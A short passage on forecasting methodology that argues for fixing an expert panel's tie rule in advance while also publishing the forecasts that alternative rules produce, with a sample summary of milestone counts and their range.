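Fixing the tie rule before the ratings arrive prevents the forecaster from choosing it for its result, but doesn't make the rule correct. Steegen et al. make the same point about preregistered studies. The published result still comes from one combination of choices, and readers can't see what the others would have produced. The panel should commit to one main rule and also publish the forecasts the alternatives produce. Fixing the list of alternatives early also helps, because an analyst can make a forecast look robust by testing only rules that barely change it.

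All of this fits in a short summary. For the small example, it could read, "The expected count is 3.3 of 6 milestones, calculated by averaging with toss-ups at 0.50. It ranges from 2.9 to 3.9 with other mappings, toss-up values and panels. Majority rule gives two yes, one no and three undecided. The experts split two against two on M3."
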